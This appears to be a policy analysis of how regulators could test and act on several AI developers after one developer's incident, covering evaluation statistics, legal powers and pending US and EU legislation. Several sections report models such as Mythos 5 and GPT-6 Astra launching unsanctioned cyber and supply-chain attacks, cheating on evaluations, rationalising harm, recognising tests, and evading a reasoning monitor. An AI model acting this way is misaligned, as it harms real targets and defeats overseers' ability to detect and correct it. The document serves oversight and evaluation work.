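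Counting runs is fairer than counting actions, because most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent. Mythos 5 took 17 actions to Sol's two, which makes this look like Anthropic's problem. Counted by runs, Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten affected and Sol for one.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 35 | 1 | 3% |
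| **Five other models together** | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The other five models averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of getting through nine runs without an incident, so these runs are weak evidence that the five are safe.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left messages and accounts on the software site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. If one model received the faulty instructions more often than another, comparing them is unfair. The incident was a good reason to test both companies' models, but it is not a reliable way to measure how they differ.

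### A mechanism that could be wrong

A week before the incident, AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counted any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to achieve the goal as cheating. If a regulator defined the fault that broadly, every developer would share it, but the regulator wouldn't know what to order any of them to repair.

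A useful explanation of a failure predicts what would stop it. Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so perhaps it honestly mistook them for part of the exercise. If so, it should have stopped once it had evidence that they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at AISI. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, added facts indicating that the maintainer and the internet were real, and let Mythos 5 continue. Another AI model simulated the internet's replies, so nobody was at risk.

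With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even though, when asked directly, it usually said the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An honest mistake is therefore a poor explanation. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favors whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

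They then tested six other models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same scenario. Five often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. But when the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Whether OpenAI's models share the mechanism depends partly on how that one question is worded, so a regulator should settle the wording before it sees any results.

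### How many clean runs are enough?

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, built a larger test of 100 simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. They ran each exercise five times and counted how often a model tried to slip malicious code into outside software. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

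If a model fails at rate p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude that rate with 95% confidence, the regulator needs enough runs to push this chance below 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

- To exclude a rate of 29.2%, it needs 9 clean runs.
- To exclude 6.3%, it needs 47.
- To exclude 1%, it needs 299.

A regulator that tested Sol only ten times would see no attack about half the time.

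Hundreds of runs are affordable. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in Zero Energy, a harder AISI exercise, a typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $128,000, and many could be done at the same time.

It is harder to make the runs independent. Five attempts at one exercise partly repeat each other, because an exercise that tempts a model once will probably tempt it again. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

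Effective runs = runs ÷ [1 + (runs per exercise − 1) × correlation]

If each exercise is run five times and the results of those runs have a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs provide only about as much information as 100 independent runs and can rule out only rates above roughly 3%. A regulator with money for 300 runs should therefore write as many different exercises as it can.

The regulator must also decide in advance what rate of misbehavior is too high. In a later round of AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 attacked in 0.3% of runs. A hundred independent runs would miss a rate that low about three times in four, but with unlimited runs a regulator could probably catch almost any model misbehaving once. AISI offers a tool that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they have settled. A regulator could use something similar if it published the stopping rule first. Otherwise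 B could accuse it of stopping when it got the answer it wanted.

### What a clean test is worth

Enough runs of the wrong test prove nothing. Suppose that, before testing, the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that B shares A's fault. Its test catches 80% of the developers that have the fault and never flags one that doesn't. If B passes, Bayes' rule gives:

Chance that B has the fault = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

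That is one chance in six, which is low enough to move B to the back of the queue but not to close its case. A clean result from a second test that also catches 80% of cases would lower the figure to about 4%, if the two tests miss cases for unrelated reasons. A second simulation with the same unrealistic feature might hardly change it. A search of B's records is likely to miss different cases than the test does, which is a good reason to do one after a clean test.

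Failing a test can also mean less than it seems. Suppose B has little in common with A, so that the initial chance is only 10%, and the test wrongly flags one healthy developer in ten. If B fails, the chance that it has the fault is:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%

The regulator should then repeat the test or look for other evidence before it orders anything expensive. The initial chance is a judgment based on what design records show, such as a common ancestor or supplier, so the regulator should write down its reasons and check whether a different initial chance would change its decision.

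### Models that recognize a test

AISI ran its supply-chain test on eight models for the November report by Järviniemi and colleagues. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were slightly higher than in September.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
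| **Opus 4.8** | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 5** | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Mythos 5.1** | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 5.5** | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Both zeros are doubtful. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, so it might attack if doing so were easier. Opus 5.5 gave a better reason, but Anthropic's newer models often suspected that the exercise was a test of their conduct, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behaved better or had only become better at recognizing tests. In the example above, if recognition reduced the share of faulty developers that the test detects from 80% to 40%, a clean result would leave a 37.5% chance that B has the fault.

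Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it expected no real harm. But some of its evidence was wrong. According to Souly and colleagues, it called a string fake for having 63 characters when the string had the correct 64. The attacks also went outside its instructions, whether or not they could hurt anyone.

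To address this, AISI made the simulation more realistic, partly by letting the AI model that ran it go back and correct its mistakes. A regulator should also read the tested models' reasoning and separately report the runs in which a model suspected a test. This requires the full reasoning, which AISI had for all eight models.

One team should run the same test on every company's models, because even small differences between tests can change the results. In Anthropic's own simulation of one of its incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's test. These figures don't contradict each other, because the scenarios and the definitions of failure were different. But a regulator that compared companies using each one's results from its own test could easily blame the wrong company.

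AISI mainly used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run its simulations, including those that tested OpenAI's models. AISI's researchers checked the AI grading by hand, but OpenAI could still object because AI judges tend to favor models that resemble them. A regulator could respond by using another company's model to rerun some of the simulations.

### Safeguards off, then on

AISI tested the models without their cyber classifiers, but the public versions run with classifiers on. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

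The regulator should therefore run each test twice, first with the filters off to learn whether B's model has the same weakness as A's, and then with them on to learn whether B's customers are exposed to it. If B fails the first test and passes the second, the regulator has little reason to take its product off the market. It could instead require B to keep the filters on and to give notice before changing them.

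That would not protect anyone from B's internal tests, where developers often turn the filters off, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in. For such tests, the unfiltered result is the realistic one, and the remedy is a better-isolated test environment that someone monitors.

### Old records and sworn answers

Records of past work can reveal failures that no test would provoke, but a search of those records can miss some. Anthropic's search after the Hugging Face incident overlooked a set of transcripts and so missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while collecting files for METR, the outside research group. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

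A search that finds all four known incidents could still miss many others. One that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. For a stronger test, a regulator could plant 30 invented break-ins in copies of B's records without telling B's staff where they are. If the search finds all 30, it probably catches at least 90% of incidents like them.

The search should examine a model's actions before its explanations. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Network connections, new accounts and uploaded files are harder to explain away. AISI detected its own incident through unusual traffic, then scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews'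 *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Outside investigators may also need models that will discuss an attack. Axios reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to analyze its break-in after guardrails on US models interfered with the work.

Sworn answers can fill some gaps, such as who knew about an alert and which records the company has deleted. Since a licensee may lie, as FirstEnergy's staff did about Davis-Besse, the regulator should ask for facts that records can confirm. For example, it should ask "How many times did you run this test, with which filters on, and how many runs failed?" rather than "Is your model vulnerable?", which is likely to get a carefully hedged answer.

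An honest answer can also be wrong. In September, Anthropic revised its July explanation that Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise. It concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. OpenAI has corrected published results from a health test of GPT-6 Astra after finding it had configured the test wrongly. Developers should have a continuing duty to correct their answers, and should face no penalty for promptly correcting an honest mistake. A penalty would give them a reason to say as little as possible the first time.

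### The same failure with different causes

Like the models in Anthropic's blackmail study, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 did similar things for different reasons when they attacked real companies. Mythos 5 insisted its surroundings were simulated, while Opus 4.7 recognized its target was real but assumed it had permission. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to stop Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous.

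A regulator can use this method on models from different companies by making the same change to A's and B's tests and seeing whether both failures stop. OpenAI points out that the agents in the AISI incident had not been told explicitly how they could use the internet. To check whether vague instructions could explain GPT-6 Astra's attacks, Souly and colleagues added a sentence that put everything not listed as in scope off limits. In the ten exercises that had provoked the most attacks, Astra's attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, so most but not all of the failures there depended on the wording. If the sentence had no effect on another developer's model, the two developers would probably need different repairs.

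A flaw in the test can also make unrelated models appear to share a vulnerability. In the Zero Energy exercise, two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. But a misconfigured router let them reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security. If models from two companies had both got in that way, the result would have reflected the router error rather than a vulnerability in both models. The regulator should fix such errors and rerun the test before announcing a shared vulnerability.

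An independent body is best placed to make these comparisons, because each developer can see only its own training records. It may still not find a root cause. AISI lacked detailed information about how the models were trained, and even Anthropic, which had that information, could not identify a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The regulator may be able to show only that two failures occur in the same conditions and respond to the same repair. That would justify ordering both companies to make the repair, but not blaming a particular training method.

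METR already has part of this role. Its agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. AISI, whose own choices contributed to its incident, is also giving METR its transcripts. METR needs Anthropic's consent to extend the agreement, which is the arrangement's weakness. Under a license, the regulator should decide how long the reviewer stays.

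### What competitors can tell each other

Developers could compare causes directly, but they are competitors, and US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a rival how a jailbreak works is unlikely to be a problem in itself. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information should not raise antitrust concerns. A meeting about a jailbreak becomes risky if it turns into a discussion of release dates, prices or which customers to drop. Three developers that agree to delay their models could face a lawsuit even if they have a good safety reason.

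The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats. It probably covers the details of a break-in, but it is less clear that it covers a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon. The act also has an expiration date, so a license statute should have its own exemption, limited to technical information about a suspected shared fault.

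The simplest precaution is for each developer to report separately to the regulator or its independent reviewer. The reviewer then tells the others how to test for the fault and repair it, but leaves out commercial plans, because an intermediary that passes those along offers no protection. The regulator should also decide for itself whether to delay or suspend models, instead of asking the developers to agree.

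AISI and Anthropic protected confidential material during their investigation by letting a few researchers at each organization analyze complete transcripts, while a larger group could read versions with sensitive information removed. A reviewer investigating several developers would need separate files for each, so that one developer's engineers could learn what went wrong at another without reading its source code.

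### Testing with a working exploit

Whoever tests B's model needs the jailbreak that worked on A's. Every additional copy makes a leak more likely, and criminals may try the leaked jailbreak on B's model before B can repair it. The regulator can reduce this risk by running the jailbreak on B's model in a secure facility, without giving it to B. The regulator then needs to share details only if the model fails, and can limit them to what a few named engineers need for the repair.

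Existing reporting channels are a weak foundation for proving that a vulnerability is shared. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

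OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreak reports, but researchers who join those programs must sign nondisclosure agreements. It is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may then warn another. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows researchers to do so. A license could require every developer to allow it and bar agreements that keep a researcher from telling the regulator.

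Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would verify a jailbreak, then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. Everyone notified would keep it secret for a limited time while the developers fixed it. The idea comes from CERT/CC, a center that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much the members use the agreement.

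*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that attempts to adapt existing reporting processes to AI security will fail, in part because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability or how to treat the intellectual property involved. Ownership is hard to settle when one jailbreak works on four companies' models, but that is also the best reason for a clearinghouse, since none of the four would have to own the vulnerability. Deciding when to end the secrecy is harder. A software company can often fix a flaw with one patch, while a developer that blocks one wording of a jailbreak may still be vulnerable to another. The regulator could set a deadline of a few weeks, retest each model with new variations, and then publish which developers had the fault and how long they took to repair it, but not the exploit.

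## Which laws and bills let a government act on several AI developers at once?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that requires a regulator to review other developers after an incident at one. The European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still send the same questions to several developers, and the European Commission can then restrict a model or take it off the market. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would each let a federal department stop a model, and Anthropic has drafted a rival bill, the AEGIS Act. All three bills would apply to one developer's models at a time.

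In the table, A had the incident and B is a peer developer.

| | Whom the government can reach | What it must show first | Can it use evidence about A against B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Any number of developers, with a separate request to each | For questions, only that it needs the answers to check compliance | Yes, as a reason to question or test B |
| **FTC orders to answer questions** | Any number of companies | No violation | Yes, but it must prove its case against B separately |
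| **California and New York law** | A developer that breaks its own duties | A violation | Rarely |
| **FRONTIER Act** | One developer per order, and one or more of its models | An imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, if it supports a finding about B's model |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | The company "at issue" in an incident | That an incident has occurred | Probably not, unless B has had an incident too |
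| **AEGIS Act draft** | A model that the government takes to court | A foreseeable and imminent risk of very large harm | If the judge finds it persuasive |

### The European Commission's powers

Articles 90 to 93 of the EU's AI Act give the European Commission graded powers over general-purpose models, somewhat like the NRC's. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists that suspects a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level can alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover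 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and sent information requests the same month. It can send these requests without an alert or an incident. Each request goes to one developer and must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, but the Commission can send identical questions to five developers on the same day. It can therefore use Article 91 to review a whole class of developers, although the article wasn't written for that purpose.

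The Commission needs more evidence to require B to reduce a systemic risk (roughly, a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market). The AI Office must first have evaluated B's model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". A's failure can be the reason for that evaluation but can't replace it. Article 93 attaches no such condition to withdrawing a model, even though withdrawal is the harsher measure. The Commission would still have a hard time defending a withdrawal of B's model on evidence about A alone, because EU law generally requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate.

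The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, a gap that matters for incidents like those of 2026. If the Commission responded to another break-in like the one at Hugging Face by asking developers how they isolate unreleased models during tests, the developers could argue that the question was outside its powers.

### The FTC and the states

The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, began an industry-wide probe of AI developers in 2026. The agency has two main ways to compel answers. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions, normally under oath, without alleging that any of them broke the law. This power is the closest equivalent in general US law to the NRC's 50.54(f) letter. In September 2025 the FTC used it to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, the same questions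 about companion chatbots. The other tool is a civil investigative demand, which the FTC uses to investigate a possible violation. In November 2023 the commissioners approved a ten-year resolution that makes these demands easier to issue in AI cases.

The FTC can get answers from companies more easily than it can act against them. It cannot suspend a model just because the model is dangerous. It must show that the company did something unfair or deceptive, such as advertising an untested filter as tested.

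Under an unusual rule in the FTC Act, if the FTC wins a contested case and orders developer A to stop an unfair or deceptive practice, it can later seek civil penalties from developer B for the same practice, even though B had no part in the case. B must have actually known that the practice was unlawful, so the FTC mails companies a notice of the earlier decision. A settlement with A doesn't count, and B can insist on a fresh trial of the facts. The rule is useful against a misleading claim that many companies make, but not in the week after a jailbreak, because a contested case can take years.

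The US government has also required information from frontier developers as a group before. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and their safety test results. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that Congress has to renew periodically. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

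The state laws mostly require disclosure. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office can share the report with other parts of government, and it must publish anonymized summaries every year starting in 2027. Other developers could wait many months for a summary too vague to act on. New York's law sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois lawmakers also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors treat that bill as closely related to the California and New York laws.

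A state attorney general can punish developer B under these laws if B breaks its own duties. The incident at developer A gives the state a reason to look at B, but it isn't evidence that B broke any of those duties.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. But it would not change general consumer protection law, and it would let state attorneys general sign up to receive the federal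 incident reports. A group of attorneys general could then read A's report and question B under their ordinary powers.

### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This must be a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute to that harm by helping someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, by attacking computers or committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. "Imminent" means present or impending, so the Secretary can act before anyone is hurt.

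An order against A would run as follows:

- **Day 0.** The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. She or he must give A notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
- **By day 10.** A can apply for a hearing.
- **Within 30 days of the application.** The Secretary must decide. The government has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and must give A all the information behind it.
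- **Day 45 at the latest.** The provisional order lapses, unless a final order with a full written finding has replaced it.
- **90 days after the final order.** That order lapses too, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding.

The provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If A applies on day 0 and the Secretary decides on time, the order can last at most 37 days without a final order. A normally cannot go to court until there is a final order, so it could lose its main product for more than a month on a preliminary determination that no judge has reviewed.

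Under the FRONTIER Act, each order must identify "the frontier developer" and the model or models it covers, so a single order cannot suspend A, B and C. The clauses on derived models extend an order to A's relaunched models, but apparently not to an independent developer's. The Secretary could serve three mostly identical orders on the same day, but each would need its own determination and could lead to its own hearing and lawsuit.

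The harder part is that B's order must describe, "with reasonable particularity", the circumstances at B that create the danger. Suppose A's agents got out of a vendor's test environment and attacked a power company, and the Secretary knows that B is running equally capable agents in the same environment. A's incident could then supply most of the case against B, even though nothing has gone wrong at B. If the Secretary knows only that B trains its models in a similar way, the order would probably fail. The June jailbreak of Fable 5 would have been a weak basis for an order against anyone if Anthropic's account of it was right.

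Section 8 would also bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. A letter like the one that Commerce sent Anthropic in June would be unenforceable if it were based on such a risk. The restriction does not cover questions, so the FTC could keep asking them.

### Testing B without stopping it

Section 5(h) contains a less drastic power that is better suited to a class-wide review. After an incident, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, could order an extra assessment of any "very large" developer, meaning one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. That definition probably covers only a handful of companies.

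The Under Secretary may order such an assessment to "monitor significant changes in risk, including after a critical safety incident". The bill does not explicitly require the incident to have happened at the developer being assessed. B's lawyers could reply that A's incident changed what people know about B's risk but not the risk itself. A better argument for the Under Secretary is that the section also allows an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If B's last assessment cleared a safeguard that has just failed at A, the Under Secretary plainly has the power to check that result again. Congress could settle the matter by adding "at any frontier developer" after "critical safety incident".

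Smaller frontier developers must report their own incidents within 72 hours, but the bill doesn't let the Under Secretary order an assessment of them after another developer's incident.

### A's report as evidence against B

Whether developers report promptly depends partly on what the government can do with the report. The AI Incident Reporting Act, another U.S. House bill, bars the government from using a report in a case against the developer that filed it. The bill doesn't bar using the report in cases against other developers, and it expressly lets agencies use the information to prevent a risk to public safety. So if developer A reports that a vendor's filter failed, Commerce could use the report to warn or investigate developer B.

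One clause makes this less clear because it bars governments from using the information to regulate "the covered model developer" without repeating that the term means the developer that filed the report. A court would probably read it that way, but B could argue that it is a covered model developer too.

The same bill would let Commerce question all covered developers indirectly, by subpoenaing their records to find out whether they had failed to report an incident. After Anthropic's disclosures in July 2026, Commerce could have used such a power to ask Meta and Google whether their models had also reached real systems during tests. It would not have needed to show that they shared Anthropic's fault, because it would have been checking their compliance with the reporting law.

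The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem, because it could expose A's secrets to B. If the Secretary relies on A's confidential records to suspend B's model, B is entitled at its hearing to "all information on which the Secretary relied". Section 8 has no exception for a competitor's trade secrets. It is fair for B to see the evidence against it, but a developer that expects its training records to reach a rival will write shorter incident reports. US courts usually solve this by letting a party's outside lawyers and experts read the material under an order that forbids them to show it to the party's staff. The bill should authorize hearing officers to do the same.

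### When a verifier loses its license

The FRONTIER Act licenses only independent verification organizations, the outside firms that assess very large developers. This creates a second way for an incident at one developer to affect others, because a single verifier may assess several of them.

The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license on any of several grounds, including that models it verified turned out not to be safe enough. The verifier can avoid revocation on this ground by showing that it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out the fix. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the June 2026 draft on which the bill is based mentions failures of independence, obsolete methods and noncompliance as grounds, but not this one.

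Suppose V, a licensed verifier, assesses three very large developers, A, B and C. A has a serious incident, and the Under Secretary revokes V's license because V had approved the safeguard that failed. B and C have done nothing wrong, but they must now replace V because the FRONTIER Act requires every very large developer to retain a licensed verifier. The bill gives them no set period to find a replacement. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, so B and C could each face up to $60 million if they needed 60 days to hire another verifier. The Under Secretary could prevent this by writing a grace period into the licensing regulations, and it would be unreasonable not to.

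The bill does not cancel V's old reports. How much doubt the revocation casts on them depends on the reason for the revocation.

| Why V lost its license | What this means for V's report on B |
|---|---|
| **V's plan was misleading, or V didn't follow it** | The report may be worthless, and a new verifier should repeat the main tests |
| **V lost its independence from the industry** | The report is doubtful if V wrote it after the conflict of interest began |
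| **A model that V approved was not safe enough** | It depends on whether V tested B's model in the same way as A's |
| **V's methods became obsolete** | The report is out of date, and so is any other verifier's report that used the same methods |
| **V broke some other duty, such as a filing deadline** | Possibly nothing |

The case in the fourth row has the widest effect. If three verifiers all rely on the same benchmark, and models learn to recognize it as a test, all three verifiers' methods are obsolete. Revoking only V's license would then punish V because its client happened to be the one that had the incident.

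Verifiers must also report problems on their own initiative. If new information convinces V that an earlier finding about B is no longer valid, V must tell B and the Under Secretary within seven days. If V concludes that B's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. V will often be the first outsider to know that A and B have the same weakness, because it has examined both. But the bill lets developers impose confidentiality terms on verifiers to protect trade secrets, and A's terms could keep V from using what it learned at A in its reports on B. The regulations should exempt information about a suspected shared fault from these terms.

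Accounting had a similar problem in 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited more than 2,000 public companies, and most of them had nothing to do with Enron. The Securities and Exchange Commission let affected companies file unaudited accounts on time and gave them 60 days to supply audited ones. An AI regulator could give B 60 days to hire a new verifier, while requiring B to keep its safeguards in place and retest the safeguard that failed at A.

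Andersen's former clients could choose among four other big firms. If only two or three AI verifiers are licensed, the others may not have the capacity to take over V's clients. An Under Secretary who knows this will be reluctant to revoke V's license even when V deserves it. Under the bill, Congress's audit agency would report annually on how many verifiers there are and how much work they can take on, which would give at least some warning of a shortage.

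### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. These figures are far below those in the FRONTIER Act, but under the Kill Switch Act the harm must already have happened. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million from outside customers the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast.

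The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the department order "the covered entity at issue" to take proportionate action once it determines that an incident has occurred. If A's model causes a disaster, the entity at issue is A. Even if B's model had the same flaw, the department could not order B to act until that model caused a disaster too. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a broader power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds as if it would include B's.

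The bill treats developers as a class in one respect, which is that the department would have to write rules requiring all covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. If one company's off switch failed, the department could check whether another company had complied with the rules, and so whether its switch works.

The two House bills also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law can authorize a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to Section 8. If Congress passed both bills, it would need to add that reference to the AI Kill Switch Act. Otherwise, a developer could challenge Homeland Security's order by arguing that only Commerce may issue it.

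### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft's harm thresholds are about the same as those in the FRONTIER Act, and it would also bar other agencies from suspending a model.

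In a class-wide case, this would protect B better than the FRONTIER Act does, because a judge would hear B's argument that it doesn't share A's fault before B lost its product, rather than weeks afterward. But Commerce would need to prepare a court case against each developer while the danger continued. Courts can act within hours in an emergency, so the delay could be short if the evidence is ready, but after one developer's incident the government usually lacks evidence about the others.

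Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would register with Commerce instead of obtaining a license. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, objected that the draft sets no standards for them, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Bullock's argument is strong because the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. Registration does keep B from losing its verifier overnight, but only by letting an evaluator that missed a serious fault at A continue assessing B.

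Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". That change would not address the objections about courts and evaluators.

### The bills at the end of 2026

None of these bills had become law by the start of December. Any that Congress doesn't pass before January 3, 2027, when the new Congress convenes, will expire and have to be reintroduced. Lieu wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before then.

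The FRONTIER Act is changing the most. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, asked for new language on containing AI systems because of the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The new version, which Trahan summarized in November, would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. It would also expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues relay, but Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

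Two other proposals would affect the whole industry. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The pause would apply to every developer, whether or not they share a fault. A bipartisan bill described in DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026) would set up a body to review incidents. Such a board could compare causes, as a class-wide review requires, if it can compel companies to hand over evidence. An earlier Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into US telephone companies.

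### Earlier proposals to license developers

Proposals to license AI developers predate all of these bills. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licenses. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. As a condition of the license, companies would have to test their models, manage risks and report incidents.

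The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would let an independent body audit companies seeking a license, but it has no clause covering licensees as a class and does not provide for reviewing one licensee because of an incident at another. The same senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing program before deployment, but it has no procedure for reopening one developer's results when another's system fails. Representative Jayapal's charter proposal has no bill text yet, so it cannot be checked for a similar provision.

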